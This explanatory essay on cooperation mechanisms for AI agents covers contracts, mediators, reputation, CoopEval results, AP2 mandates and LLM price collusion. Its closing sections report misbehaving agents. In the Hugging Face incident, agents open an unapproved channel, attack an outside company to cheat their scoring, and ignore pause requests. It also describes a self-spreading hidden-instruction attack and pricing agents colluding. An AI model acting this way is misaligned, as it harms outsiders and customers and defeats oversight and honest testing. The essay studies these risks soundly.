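The players and the game were the same in every row. With direct comparison, changing the test moved the models from almost always defecting to mostly cooperating. Decision theory puzzles produced less cooperation than personality questions, even though they seem more relevant to the game. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* adds that models tend to overestimate how similar they are to one another.

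This makes a similarity score risky to rely on. If the manufacturer could choose the test, it would pick one that made the two agents look alike. It could then use an agent that always defects, as GPT 5.4 mini did, and earn 3 from any customer that trusted the score. A standard would at least have to specify a relevant test and require somebody independent to run it and repeat it after every update. Even then, a score for two models would not cover the prompts the two companies later wrote for them.

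### Revealing a secret only to those who won't exploit it

Companies often have good reasons to keep their decision rules private. Oesterheld mentions trading programs, whose owners don't want competitors to see how the programs work because one trader's gain is usually another's loss. A purchasing agent's code might reveal the highest price the retailer would pay. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest conditional disclosure, in which a party reveals private information only to those who will not exploit it.

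Suppose the retailer's secret is the date on which its sale begins. If the manufacturer knew the date, it could plan its deliveries better and both companies would save money. It could also work out that the retailer was desperate and raise the price. With payoffs like those in the delivery game:

| | Retailer earns | Manufacturer earns |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer keeps the date secret | 1 | 1 |
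| The retailer reveals it, and the manufacturer uses it only for planning | 2 | 2 |
| The retailer reveals it, and the manufacturer raises the price | 0 | 3 |

A manufacturer that already knows the date does best by raising the price. The retailer can foresee this, so it keeps the date to itself and both earn 1. If the retailer's agent can first inspect the program that sets the manufacturer's prices, it reveals the date only if the price can't depend on it. The manufacturer then earns 1 with a program that would exploit the date and 2 with one that ignores it, so choosing the program that ignores the date is in its own interest.

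If a short program sets the price, the check might only involve confirming that the sale date isn't among its inputs. The retailer would also need to know that the planning software can't pass the date to whoever approves the final price. If a language model sets the price, the retailer faces the same difficulty as before, because proof of which model is running doesn't show how that model would use the date.

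The retailer must also apply its condition consistently. If it demanded an inspection only when its sale was approaching, the manufacturer would learn from the demand that the retailer was in a hurry.

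## How contracts, mediators and reputation make cooperation pay

A retailer that can't inspect its supplier's decision rule may be able to make double-booking a lorry unprofitable. Tewolde and colleagues compare four "cooperation mechanisms" for doing this: contracts, mediators, repeated business and reputation. Under all four, companies keep every option they had in the original delivery game, and no money is added from outside.

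### A contract that makes the defector pay

Suppose both companies sign a contract under which a party that defects pays *t* to a party that cooperates.

| Payoffs (buyer, supplier) | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | (2, 2) | (*t*, 3 − *t*) |
| Buyer defects | (3 − *t*, *t*) | (1, 1) |

If the other side cooperates, a company earns 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If the other side defects, it earns *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating therefore earns more in both cases when *t* is more than 1. At *t* = 1.5, a supplier that double-books on a reliable customer earns 1.5 instead of 3, and the customer gets 1.5 instead of nothing.

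Each company can expect 2 with the contract and 1 without it, so both have a reason to sign. If only the retailer promised to pay if its agent defected, its agent would cooperate, the manufacturer's would defect, and the retailer would end up with 0. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie (2005), who showed that payments each party commits to on its own don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

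This assumes that the defector always pays. If the injured party collects only with probability *r*, the expected payment is *rt*, so *t* must be more than 1/*r*. A manufacturer that pays for only half of its breaches would have to owe more than 2 for each one.

Contracts also cost something to write and enforce. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that comparisons of mechanisms mostly leave out these costs. In the delivery game, if the contract cost each company more than 1 unit per delivery, both would do better without it.

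### A mediator that cooperates only if both delegate

A mediator is a third party that can act on the companies' behalf. A freight platform, for example, might offer to decide for any company that delegates to it. Its published rule would be to cooperate for both companies if both delegate, and to defect for the one that delegates if the other doesn't.

| A company's own payoff | Other company delegates | Other company cooperates | Other company defects |
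|---|---|---|---|
| It delegates | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| It cooperates | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| It defects | 1 | 3 | 1 |

A company never earns less by delegating than by choosing another option, and it earns more if the other company also delegates. The mediator's rule resembles Tennenholtz's program that cooperates only with a copy of itself, but the companies don't have to read each other's code. They have to give the platform control over the lorry booking and the order, and trust it to follow its rule.

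### Repeated business and reputation

If the retailer orders chairs every month, it can punish a double-booking by defecting on later orders. Suppose there is a chance δ of another delivery after each one, and both companies cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. A company that keeps cooperating can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A company that defects earns 3 in that round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.8, a cooperator can expect 10 and a defector 7.

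Cooperation depends on the companies not knowing which delivery will be the last. If they know, both defect on the final order because neither has future business to lose. That removes the reason to cooperate on the order before it, and so on back to the first. Permanent punishment can also end a profitable relationship by mistake, since a customer may be unable to tell a broken-down lorry from a double-booked one. Tit for tat is more forgiving because it returns to cooperation when the other side does.

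Reputation can deter a manufacturer from cheating even if it never meets the same customer twice, provided new customers can see how it treated earlier ones and defect if it cheated. Suppose a breach is entered in the shared record with probability *v*. By cheating, the manufacturer gains 1 extra unit now but, if the breach is recorded, loses 1 unit in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, it does at least as well by cooperating when *v*δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1. At δ = 0.8, recording a quarter of breaches would be enough, while at δ = 0.6, two-thirds would have to be recorded. A manufacturer that could easily take a new name would escape the punishment.

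Reputations are also hard to interpret because a customer has to defect to punish a cheat. A third company that sees only this defection can't tell whether the customer was punishing or cheating. To find out, it would also need the record of the customer's former partner, and perhaps the records of that partner's partners.

The mechanisms therefore need different things from a standard:

| Mechanism | Identity | Records | Enforcement |
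|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Proof of who signed | The terms, and evidence of who defected | Somebody who can collect the payment |
| Mediator | Proof that each company delegated | The published rule, and a log of what the mediator did | The mediator's control over the booking and the order |
| Repetition | A way to recognise the same counterparty | Each company's own files | The injured company |
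| Reputation | A name that is expensive to replace | A history that strangers can read and trust | Future counterparties |

In *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit of its curriculum, the Cooperative AI Foundation notes that designing a mechanism from above requires enough control over the agents' environment to set the rules. Whoever has that control may not want to promote cooperation. A marketplace could require every trader to sign a standard contract, but two companies that deal directly over A2A have no marketplace operator and would have to agree on a contract or mediator themselves. Agent IDs could be a compromise, because a government might issue them and each company could then decide for itself whether to avoid agents with no ID or a bad history.

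### Cooperation becomes possible, but so does continued defection

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. It applies to any game that has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers. In the delivery game, these are mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Under a contract or a mediator, the players can reach the better payoffs in equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and reputation if another round is likely enough.

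The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that at every point in the game, even after somebody has cheated, no player can gain by unilaterally departing from the plan. This rules out threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out. For reputation, the proof requires records that include how partners' partners behaved. If the records show only a player's own interactions, Tewolde and colleagues prove the weaker result that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium.

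The proofs use a similar strategy, in which everyone follows the cooperative plan, and if anyone departs from it, everyone returns to the original equilibrium.

However, everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. If the manufacturer won't delegate to the mediator and always defects, the retailer gains nothing by delegating. If the manufacturer rejects the contract, the retailer's signature has no effect. If future customers will defect against a company regardless of its record, it gains nothing by keeping that record clean. A standard could therefore make any of these mechanisms available and still leave both companies earning 1.

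### How language models used the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to find out which equilibrium language models reach, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. They tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1.

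The models played four main social dilemmas:

- The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as the delivery game.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the cheaper seller earned its price plus 2 and the other earned the cheaper price minus 2.
- In the Trust Game, one player decided whether to invest more money and the other decided whether to share the returns.
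- In the Public Goods Game, three players could pay into a pot, which grew by half before they divided it equally.

In the repetition and reputation setups, there was an 80% chance of another round, and the models saw results from the past three rounds. For contracts and mediators, each model proposed a design and then voted for every proposal it approved of. The winning contract took effect only if all players signed it.

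The researchers scaled the results so that universal defection scores 0 and universal cooperation scores 1. They also simulated selection pressure. The six configurations began with equal shares of a population, and those that earned more gained share over 1,000 steps, as if users were switching to them.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection | Average payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
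|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 | 1.10 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 | 1.77 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | Not calculated | 1.41 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.227 | Not calculated | 1.36 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 | 1.83 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 | 1.84 |

Contracts did best overall, but their lead was small in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where repetition also worked well. Repetition did best in the Trust Game, with an average payoff of 9.31 compared with 8.67 for contracts, so a retailer and a manufacturer that trade every month might gain little by adding a contract. Repetition worked poorly in the Traveler's Dilemma and in the three-player Public Goods Game, where GPT 5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round.

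The researchers ran each combination only three times and relied on the combined results. Even in those results, the reported margins for repetition (±0.141) and mediation (±0.082) overlap, so it is uncertain which ranks higher.

They also tested the Stag Hunt, a coordination game in which cooperating is each player's best choice if the other cooperates too. The ranking of the mechanisms nearly reversed. The two forms of reputation averaged 4.96 and 4.89, close to the 5 that full cooperation earned, while contracts averaged 4.33. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did poorly with contracts in this game. Companies that only need to agree on a message format might do better without a contract.

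Contracts could also produce very unequal results. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.557. In the Public Goods Game, Claude averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 each player gets when nobody contributes, though its results varied widely. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which uses a bargaining task, also reports that agents perform poorly in asymmetric settings. A standard contract with a payment just above 1 would at least save agents from designing their own terms.

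Even so, 81% of the contracts proposed in the Prisoner's Dilemma made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. At least one proposal usually won everyone's approval, and one good proposal was often enough for everyone to cooperate.

Without a mechanism, selection pressure favored models that defected, and GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most games, lost its share to them. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that failed to use the mechanism tended to lose share instead. This suggests that competition could strengthen cooperation once a mechanism exists. But the simulation's high scores come partly from removing weak models, and a retailer can't remove its supplier's agent.

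The models seem to have understood why cooperation benefited them. GPT 5.2 classified their written reasoning, and the most common justifications were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. None of the models is newer than 2025, so current ones may be better at using these mechanisms, or at exploiting them.

### Why richer histories did worse

Models cooperated less when they also had records of their partners' partners, even though these records should help an agent distinguish punishment from cheating. Tewolde suggests that the extra information may have become clutter. A contract states what each action will cost, while under a reputation system the agent must interpret a history, predict what its partner will do and choose a response. Under reputation, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far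 more than under the other mechanisms.

The length of the history may also matter. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models with the richer records averaged 1.54 when they saw two past rounds, 1.36 with three and 1.41 with four. They also did better when another round was less likely, even though the prospect of future rounds is supposed to make cooperation pay.

The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected. Defecting therefore carried a penalty, but a company gains little from a good record if customers treat it worse than they treat a newcomer.

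More information can help agents cooperate. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes work by Gallego in which agents cooperated more when they received four measures of social outcomes as well as their own reward. But the agents also found ways to manipulate the measures without making the group better off.

Tewolde warns that CoopEval compared specific implementations, not whole families of mechanisms. Its reputation systems gave agents raw histories but no way to agree on what counted as bad behaviour. A different system might report that a manufacturer kept 49 of its last 50 bookings and broke the other only after the customer had cheated. Agents could use that much more easily than a nested list of everybody's past deals, but somebody would have to decide who had cheated. The success of contracts and mediators may also have depended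 on the procedure for proposing and voting on them.

### Escrow, smart contracts and signed mandates

Companies already use commitment devices such as escrow. Each company could deposit more than 1 unit with a neutral party. If one company broke the agreement, the neutral party would pay that company's deposit to the other, even if the defector refused to pay. A smart contract, which is a program that usually runs on a blockchain, can hold such deposits and pay them out automatically.

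Both depend on good information about what happened. A smart contract can check whether a digital payment arrived, but it can't confirm on its own that chairs reached a loading dock. If it relies on the retailer's own scanner, the retailer could claim the deposit by falsely reporting that no chairs came. Deposits also tie up money, which is harder for a small workshop than for a large manufacturer.

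The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol for purchases by agents. The news site PYMNTS reported in *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* that more than 60 firms supported its launch. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, announced in April that Google had contributed AP2 to its work on payments. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing it.

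AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an order placed while nobody at the retailer is watching would work roughly as follows:

1. The retailer signs open mandates that set limits on the purchase and payment, such as 400 chairs for at most €30,000 by Friday. The mandates include the purchasing agent's public key.
2. The manufacturer signs a checkout, which states what it is selling and on what terms.
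3. The purchasing agent signs closed mandates for this checkout and its payment. A hash ties them to the checkout, so any later change to the price would show.
4. The manufacturer checks the purchase against the retailer's limits, and the payment companies check the payment.
5. The purchasing agent receives signed receipts for both.

These checks must run in ordinary program code, because AP2 treats an agent based on a language model as a potential attacker.

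One AP2 rule comes close to preventing the retailer from defecting by ordering from three manufacturers and cancelling two of the orders. After presenting an open mandate, the purchasing agent may not present another until it receives a receipt rejecting the first. This is meant to stop an agent from approving several purchases with the same authorisation. But the retailer could still sign separate authorisations for separate tasks.

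The manufacturer can double-book its lorry and still comply with AP2. An AP2 mandate proves consent but does not by itself enforce a bargain between agents. If the checkout specified delivery on Thursday, the retailer has strong evidence of what the manufacturer promised, but AP2 leaves disputes for others to resolve.

The evidence could still affect the manufacturer's choice by making a contract easier to enforce. Suppose the manufacturer must pay 2 units whenever the retailer can prove a breach. If the retailer can prove 40% of breaches, the expected payment is 0.8 units, and double-booking is still the better choice. If signed records raise that share to 60%, the expected payment rises to 1.2 units, and the manufacturer does better by holding the lorry.

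### Should designers change the interaction or the agents?

Some researchers have tried to make the agents themselves more cooperative, by prompting a model to adopt a prosocial persona or consider the long term, or by fine-tuning it towards moral decisions. Tewolde and colleagues, who cite this work, doubt that these methods would survive competition. An agent that cooperates unconditionally earns 0 against one that defects, so its owner has a reason to replace it. They also cite findings that models trained for stronger reasoning free-ride more, so progress in reasoning is less likely to solve the problem.

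A mechanism can work on agents that care only about their own payoff, but CoopEval gives developers a reason to train the agents too. GPT-4o had the lowest average score of the six configurations under repetition, mediation and contracts, and universal defection is always an equilibrium. Training an agent to delegate to a sound mediator or sign a fair contract could help it reach a cooperative equilibrium instead. Unlike unconditional cooperation, this needn't reduce its owner's payoff, so competition would give the owner less reason to undo the training.

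In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, object to how developers train and test AI. They call an approach solipsistic if it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback. After deployment, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt, and a strategy that exploited their old behaviour stops working. Making a system trained this way better at solving tasks would therefore not be enough to make it cooperative. The researchers describe cooperation as the process by which many parties settle on good equilibria and avoid harmful ones.

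Trivedi and colleagues agree with Tewolde and colleagues that institutions should be designed deliberately, but they also want developers to test agents against counterparties that adapt. They are more doubtful that competition will produce cooperation. In their view, selection favours cooperation only if partners are identifiable and meet repeatedly, bad behaviour has consequences, and selection works before too much damage is done. These conditions may not hold for deployed agents, because they often deal through intermediaries, and a company can retrain an agent or hide behind a shell company.

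CoopEval provided many of these conditions by design, so its results under selection are most relevant to markets where standards have already made identities and agreements reliable. The models also didn't learn during the simulation, and only their shares of the population changed. But a real company could build an agent to search for loopholes in a particular contract. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* studies this problem by adding attackers with optimised prompts to a simulated marketplace. It also tests other mechanisms, such as sanctions and judicial bodies.

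A company can't choose how its counterparty's agent was trained, so changing the rules of the interaction looks like the better option wherever somebody can enforce the new rules at a reasonable cost. For a one-off purchase too small to justify a claim, the agents' training may be the only protection.

### Mechanism cards

AI companies often publish model cards that describe a model's purpose, tests and limitations. Tewolde proposes a similar mechanism card for cooperation infrastructure. A card for the mediator in CoopEval might look like this:

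| Part of the card | Example |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure required | A third party that can act for every player who delegates |
| Formal guarantee | Cooperation can be a subgame perfect equilibrium, but universal defection can be one too |
| Implementation tested | The mediator sees how many players delegate and chooses the same action for all of them |
| Performance | Average scores from 0.243 for GPT-4o to 0.868 for Gemini with reasoning |
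| Observed failures | GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not delegate consistently; GPT-4o sometimes randomised to stay unpredictable, even after recognising that delegating was best |

A freight platform could learn from such a card that the guarantee holds only if the platform controls both companies' decisions. If it could only recommend a delivery slot, the companies could ignore the recommendation and the guarantee would not apply. A card for similarity scores would have to disclose Kundu and colleagues' finding that some models cooperated in response to scores based on coin tosses.

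It would also help if the card listed what nobody has tested. CoopEval's mediator always followed its published rule, so CoopEval didn't test how agents would cope with one that secretly favoured large customers. A platform that wrote its own card would have little reason to mention this, just as websites that assessed themselves for TRUSTe had little reason to report their own faults.

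## When connection and disclosure make outcomes worse

Shared records can deter a chair manufacturer from double-booking its lorry, but they can also help manufacturers overcharge customers. If every sales agent can see its competitors' prices, each can respond to a price cut by lowering its own price, so none has much reason to cut first.

### How visible prices help sellers collude

Suppose two manufacturers sell similar chairs and each can charge a high or a low price. The payoffs match those in the delivery game. Charging the high price counts as cooperating, although the retailer pays more as a result. A manufacturer that defects by cutting its price takes most of the orders.

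The two sellers can keep prices high by charging the low price forever once either of them cuts. How well this works depends on how soon a seller notices a cut. Suppose a cut stays secret for *k* rounds and there is a chance δ of another round after each one. The seller that cuts earns 3 in each of those *k* rounds and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of

(3 − 2δᵏ)/(1 − δ).

Keeping the price high earns 2/(1 − δ), which is at least as much as cutting it earns if δᵏ is 1/2 or more, where δ is the discount factor and k is the number of rounds a cut stays secret. At δ = 0.8, the high price lasts if cuts stay secret for three rounds but not for four. At δ = 0.99, it lasts even if they stay secret for 68. Secrecy protects customers, but it has to last longer when sellers expect to compete for longer.

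### Published prices in the Danish concrete industry

In October 1993, Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish what individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete. The firms had public list prices but gave customers large confidential discounts. The Council hoped that builders would compare the real prices and push them down.

Instead, average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, when annual inflation was 1–2%, according to *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997). The rise was largest around the city of Aarhus, where the published figures covered nearly all the local competition. The Council released its first figures in April 1994, and prices at four plants in the area rose by 20–25% between April and July. Their prices varied by up to 30% around the average early in the period but by only about 2–4% at the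 end, when the biggest discounts had disappeared.

A recovery in construction might also have raised prices, but the plants had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987, the industry produced over 50% more than in 1994 while using only about 41% of its capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved in 1994, and cement became cheaper. Albaek and colleagues conclude that publication had weakened competition. They had no prices from before January 1994 and no region without publication for comparison, so the evidence is strong but circumstantial. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996.

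The Council typically published its figures three months late, but the delay did not prevent the rise. The figures were also unusually trustworthy because they came from invoices. Albaek and colleagues doubt that a trade association could have collected equally reliable figures, since a firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to misreport its prices. Verification made the figures more useful to rivals as well as to customers. The signed receipts that agents exchange under AP2 could have the same effect if somebody published them.

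### Language models that avoid price wars

Pricing agents can arrive at high prices without any instruction to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, then wrote notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't message each other.

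The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, defined as the Nash equilibrium of a single round. One version of the prompt repeated the importance of profit, and another mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, with profits close to those of a monopolist. Neither prompt looks suspicious, so a standard requiring companies to publish their prompts might not have warned customers.

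The agents' notes suggest one reason. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether these notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its prices again. The agent set substantially higher prices than before. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price cut by lowering their own prices for several rounds, as the theory of collusion predicts.

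When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Two years of progress in reasoning had not stopped models from pricing above the competitive level. Asking a model in advance whether it would collude may not warn a merchant of this. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2024, it answered that it would not collude.

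More competitors can bring prices closer to the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 22% above that level with two patient language-model agents and 36% above it with three. The markup fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five.

Four sellers can still collude, depending on which model they use. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets with four firms, using the cheapest model from each of four developers and as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none of it because they raised prices above even the monopoly level and lost sales.

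These markets are simple simulations, and the agents learned how demand worked only by trying prices. Evidence from real petrol stations shows a similar pattern. Lee notes that in the German study by Assad and co-authors, margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

Message protocols could make collusion even easier. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. Two competing sales agents that both support A2A would also have a way to communicate.

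### Which remedies reduce collusion?

A competition authority could collect transaction prices and check them for suspicious patterns without showing them to rivals. Each customer would still receive its own quotes. In the Danish case, the authority would have collected the same invoices but kept them private. This seems the most sensible arrangement for agents' receipts, although nobody has compared it with the alternatives.

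Publishing only averages is another option, but it fails in markets with few sellers, which are the most prone to collusion. If two manufacturers learn that their average price is €70 a chair, the one that charges €75 knows that the other charges €65. With ten manufacturers of equal size, a €10 cut by one of them lowers the average by only €1, and the others can't tell who made it.

Researchers have tested other remedies directly on language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to repeat part of the experiment by Fish and colleagues and tried three interventions. Lee also summarises an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors, in which pairs of agents chose how much to produce.

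| Remedy | Result | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| A warning in the prompt | Prices fell but stayed above the competitive level | Garra |
| A ban in the prompt | No reduction in collusion | Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors |
| Enforcement from outside the agents | Less collusion | Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors |
| Payoffs reduced by expected damages | Prices close to the competitive level | Garra |
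| A new seller that sets random prices | The largest fall, to below the competitive benchmark | Garra |
| A language model against an older learning algorithm | Prices near the competitive level | *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* |
| Language models from different developers | No significant change on average | Lee |

Changing incentives worked better than adding instructions. But a real entrant wouldn't choose its prices at random, so Garra's largest effect may be the hardest to reproduce.

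The last two rows of the table show that diversity helps only if it changes how the agents respond to each other. The older algorithm, Q-learning, learns by trial and error and couldn't follow the pricing patterns that the language models tried to establish. Language models from different developers seem to follow each other's prices well enough. In Lee's experiment, markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with one agent from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. A rule requiring competitors to use different vendors would be easy to check, but these results give little reason to rely on it.

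### When the other side knows an agent's limits

Disclosure can also hurt the party that makes it. Suppose the retailer would pay up to €30,000 for its 400 chairs and the manufacturer would accept as little as €22,000. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near €26,000. If the manufacturer learns the retailer's limit, it can offer the chairs for €29,900 and refuse to bargain. The retailer's agent still does better by accepting than by walking away, but the retailer gains €100 instead of about €4,000.

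A counterparty can also exploit other disclosed limits. If the purchasing agent's certificate states that a person reviews any order above €10,000, a dishonest seller could split a bad deal into €9,900 orders to avoid review.

An agent can also reveal its weaknesses through its behaviour. Gemini tended to lead prices up in Lee's mixed markets, but once a market had settled, it responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Its competitors priced a few cents lower, and it earned the least of the three models that colluded successfully. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents.

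A payment service could check the retailer's limit and tell the manufacturer only whether an order is within it. Even that answer can leak the limit if the manufacturer can ask repeatedly. If the manufacturer knew that the limit lay within a range of €8,000, it could ask about the midpoint, halve the range with each answer, and locate the limit to within €250 in five questions. To prevent this, the service would have to answer only about firm orders or restrict the number of questions. Conditional disclosure, in which a party reveals a secret only to a program that can't exploit it, offers stronger protection, but that party must be able to inspect the program. So far, the support for both remedies is mostly theoretical, with little evidence from deployed agents.

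### Races to commit first

Commitment devices can make threats credible as well as promises. In the game where two countries claim a desert, a country whose representative can't back down gets the land, provided the other country learns this in time to yield. So each country wants to commit first, but if both commit before either sees the other's commitment, they go to war.

Suppose each country chooses at the start whether to commit or wait. If neither commits, they bargain as before and average 0.75 each.

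| A country's own payoff | Other country commits | Other country waits |
|---|---|---|
| It commits | −3 | 2 |
| It waits | 0 | 0.75 |

If the other country commits with probability *s*, a country earns 2 − 5*s* on average by committing and 0.75(1 − *s*) by waiting. The two payoffs are equal when *s* is 5/17, or about 29%, which gives the symmetric equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each country averages about 0.53 and war breaks out in about 12% of games, compared with 0.75 and 6% when neither could commit.

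Companies could enter the same race over delivery plans. The retailer could submit a program that accepts only a single large delivery, while the manufacturer submits a program that accepts only two half-loads. Readable code strengthens the temptation to commit, because a commitment works only if the other side can verify it. Software can also commit before a person can intervene.

Hammond and colleagues list limiting agents' power to commit and keeping people involved as research directions. A standard might, for example, cancel two incompatible commitments if each party made its own before seeing the other's. In the desert game, both countries would then commit, both commitments would lapse, and they would bargain for 0.75 each as before. Somebody would have to establish what each party saw and when, which could be difficult with two fast programs. Calculations support this remedy, but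 there is hardly any evidence from experiments with AI agents.

### One flaw in many agents

Companies that adopt the same protocol or model also share its flaws. Suppose 100 companies use a protocol, and each implementation of it has a 2% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If all the companies use one implementation, there is a 2% chance that all 100 fail together. If they divide evenly among ten independent implementations, there is about an 18% chance that at least one is flawed, but each flaw affects only ten companies. The expected number of companies that fail is two in both cases, but all 100 are much less likely to fail together when they use different implementations.

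Having ten implementations of a protocol won't help if the flaw is in the protocol's own rules. The implementations may also be less independent than they look, for instance if several teams copied the same library or had the same language model write their code.

When agents are connected, a fault in one can spread to others. For example, an attacker might send an agent a message containing a hidden instruction to misbehave and forward the message. If each compromised agent sends it to 20 new agents and 4% of them obey, it compromises 0.8 more on average. The attack then dies out after compromising an average of five agents, including the first. If 6% obey, each compromised agent adds 1.2 more on average, and the attack can keep growing until it runs out of new targets.

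An interoperability standard tends to let each agent reach more agents. If they all run on the same model, a message that fools one may also fool most of the others. Developers can limit whom an agent may contact and make it treat incoming messages as information instead of orders, so that a deceptive message reaches and fools fewer agents.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they set up a message board.

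METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that this effort did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

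Shared messages let the agents combine their work. Agents posted discoveries, asked for help and divided up jobs, and one assigned work to many others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. METR judges that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

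Messages also influenced what the agents were willing to do. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

The incident shows that capable agents can cooperate on a large scale at an outsider's expense. It is weaker evidence about open standards, because the agents all belonged to one company, ran mainly on one internal model and had similar tasks. They had far more in common than a retailer's agent and a manufacturer's would. They also operated under reduced safeguards and used an unapproved channel. OpenAI trains and deploys agents that communicate with each other, and does not consider communication in itself a problem. METR's investigators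 had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the transcripts, so their counts are approximate.

Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, which an operator could suspend in an emergency without disconnecting everyone else. But suspending an official channel helps only if agents can't easily open another. In the incident, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July after an outage, which happened to erase an earlier message board, and the agents had a new one by 8 July.

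Someone also has to recognise the problem. An OpenAI team had seen message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand the activity's significance. An approved channel with agent IDs and logs would at least give investigators a better record if the agents used it.

### Tests that count losses to outsiders

Many tests of cooperation would miss this kind of harm because they measure only what the participants gain. Testing each agent alone could also miss it. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz point to agents that seemed safe but could carry out cyberattacks by splitting them into tasks that looked harmless.

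In Lee's simulated market, whether a price increase counts as an improvement depends on whose gains are measured. When four firms move from the competitive price of 1.33 to the monopoly price of 2.05, their combined profit rises from about 0.33 to 0.80. A test that scored only the pricing agents would record an improvement of 0.48. Under the same demand model, the standard formula for buyers' gains gives 1.02 at the competitive price and 0.36 at the monopoly price, so buyers lose 0.66. Firms and buyers together lose 0.18.

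A test of a cooperation standard could include such buyers from the start and report their gains separately from the agents'. Deciding whom to include would be harder outside a simple market. For example, a test of OpenAI's agents that counted only the company and its own systems would have left out Hugging Face.

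## Why developers adopt some standards and resist others

Developers deciding whether to adopt a standard usually weigh their own gains and losses, not everyone else's. Because an agent can exchange orders only with agents that use the same message protocol, a protocol becomes more valuable to each user as more parties adopt it, which economists call a network effect.

### Nobody wants to adopt first

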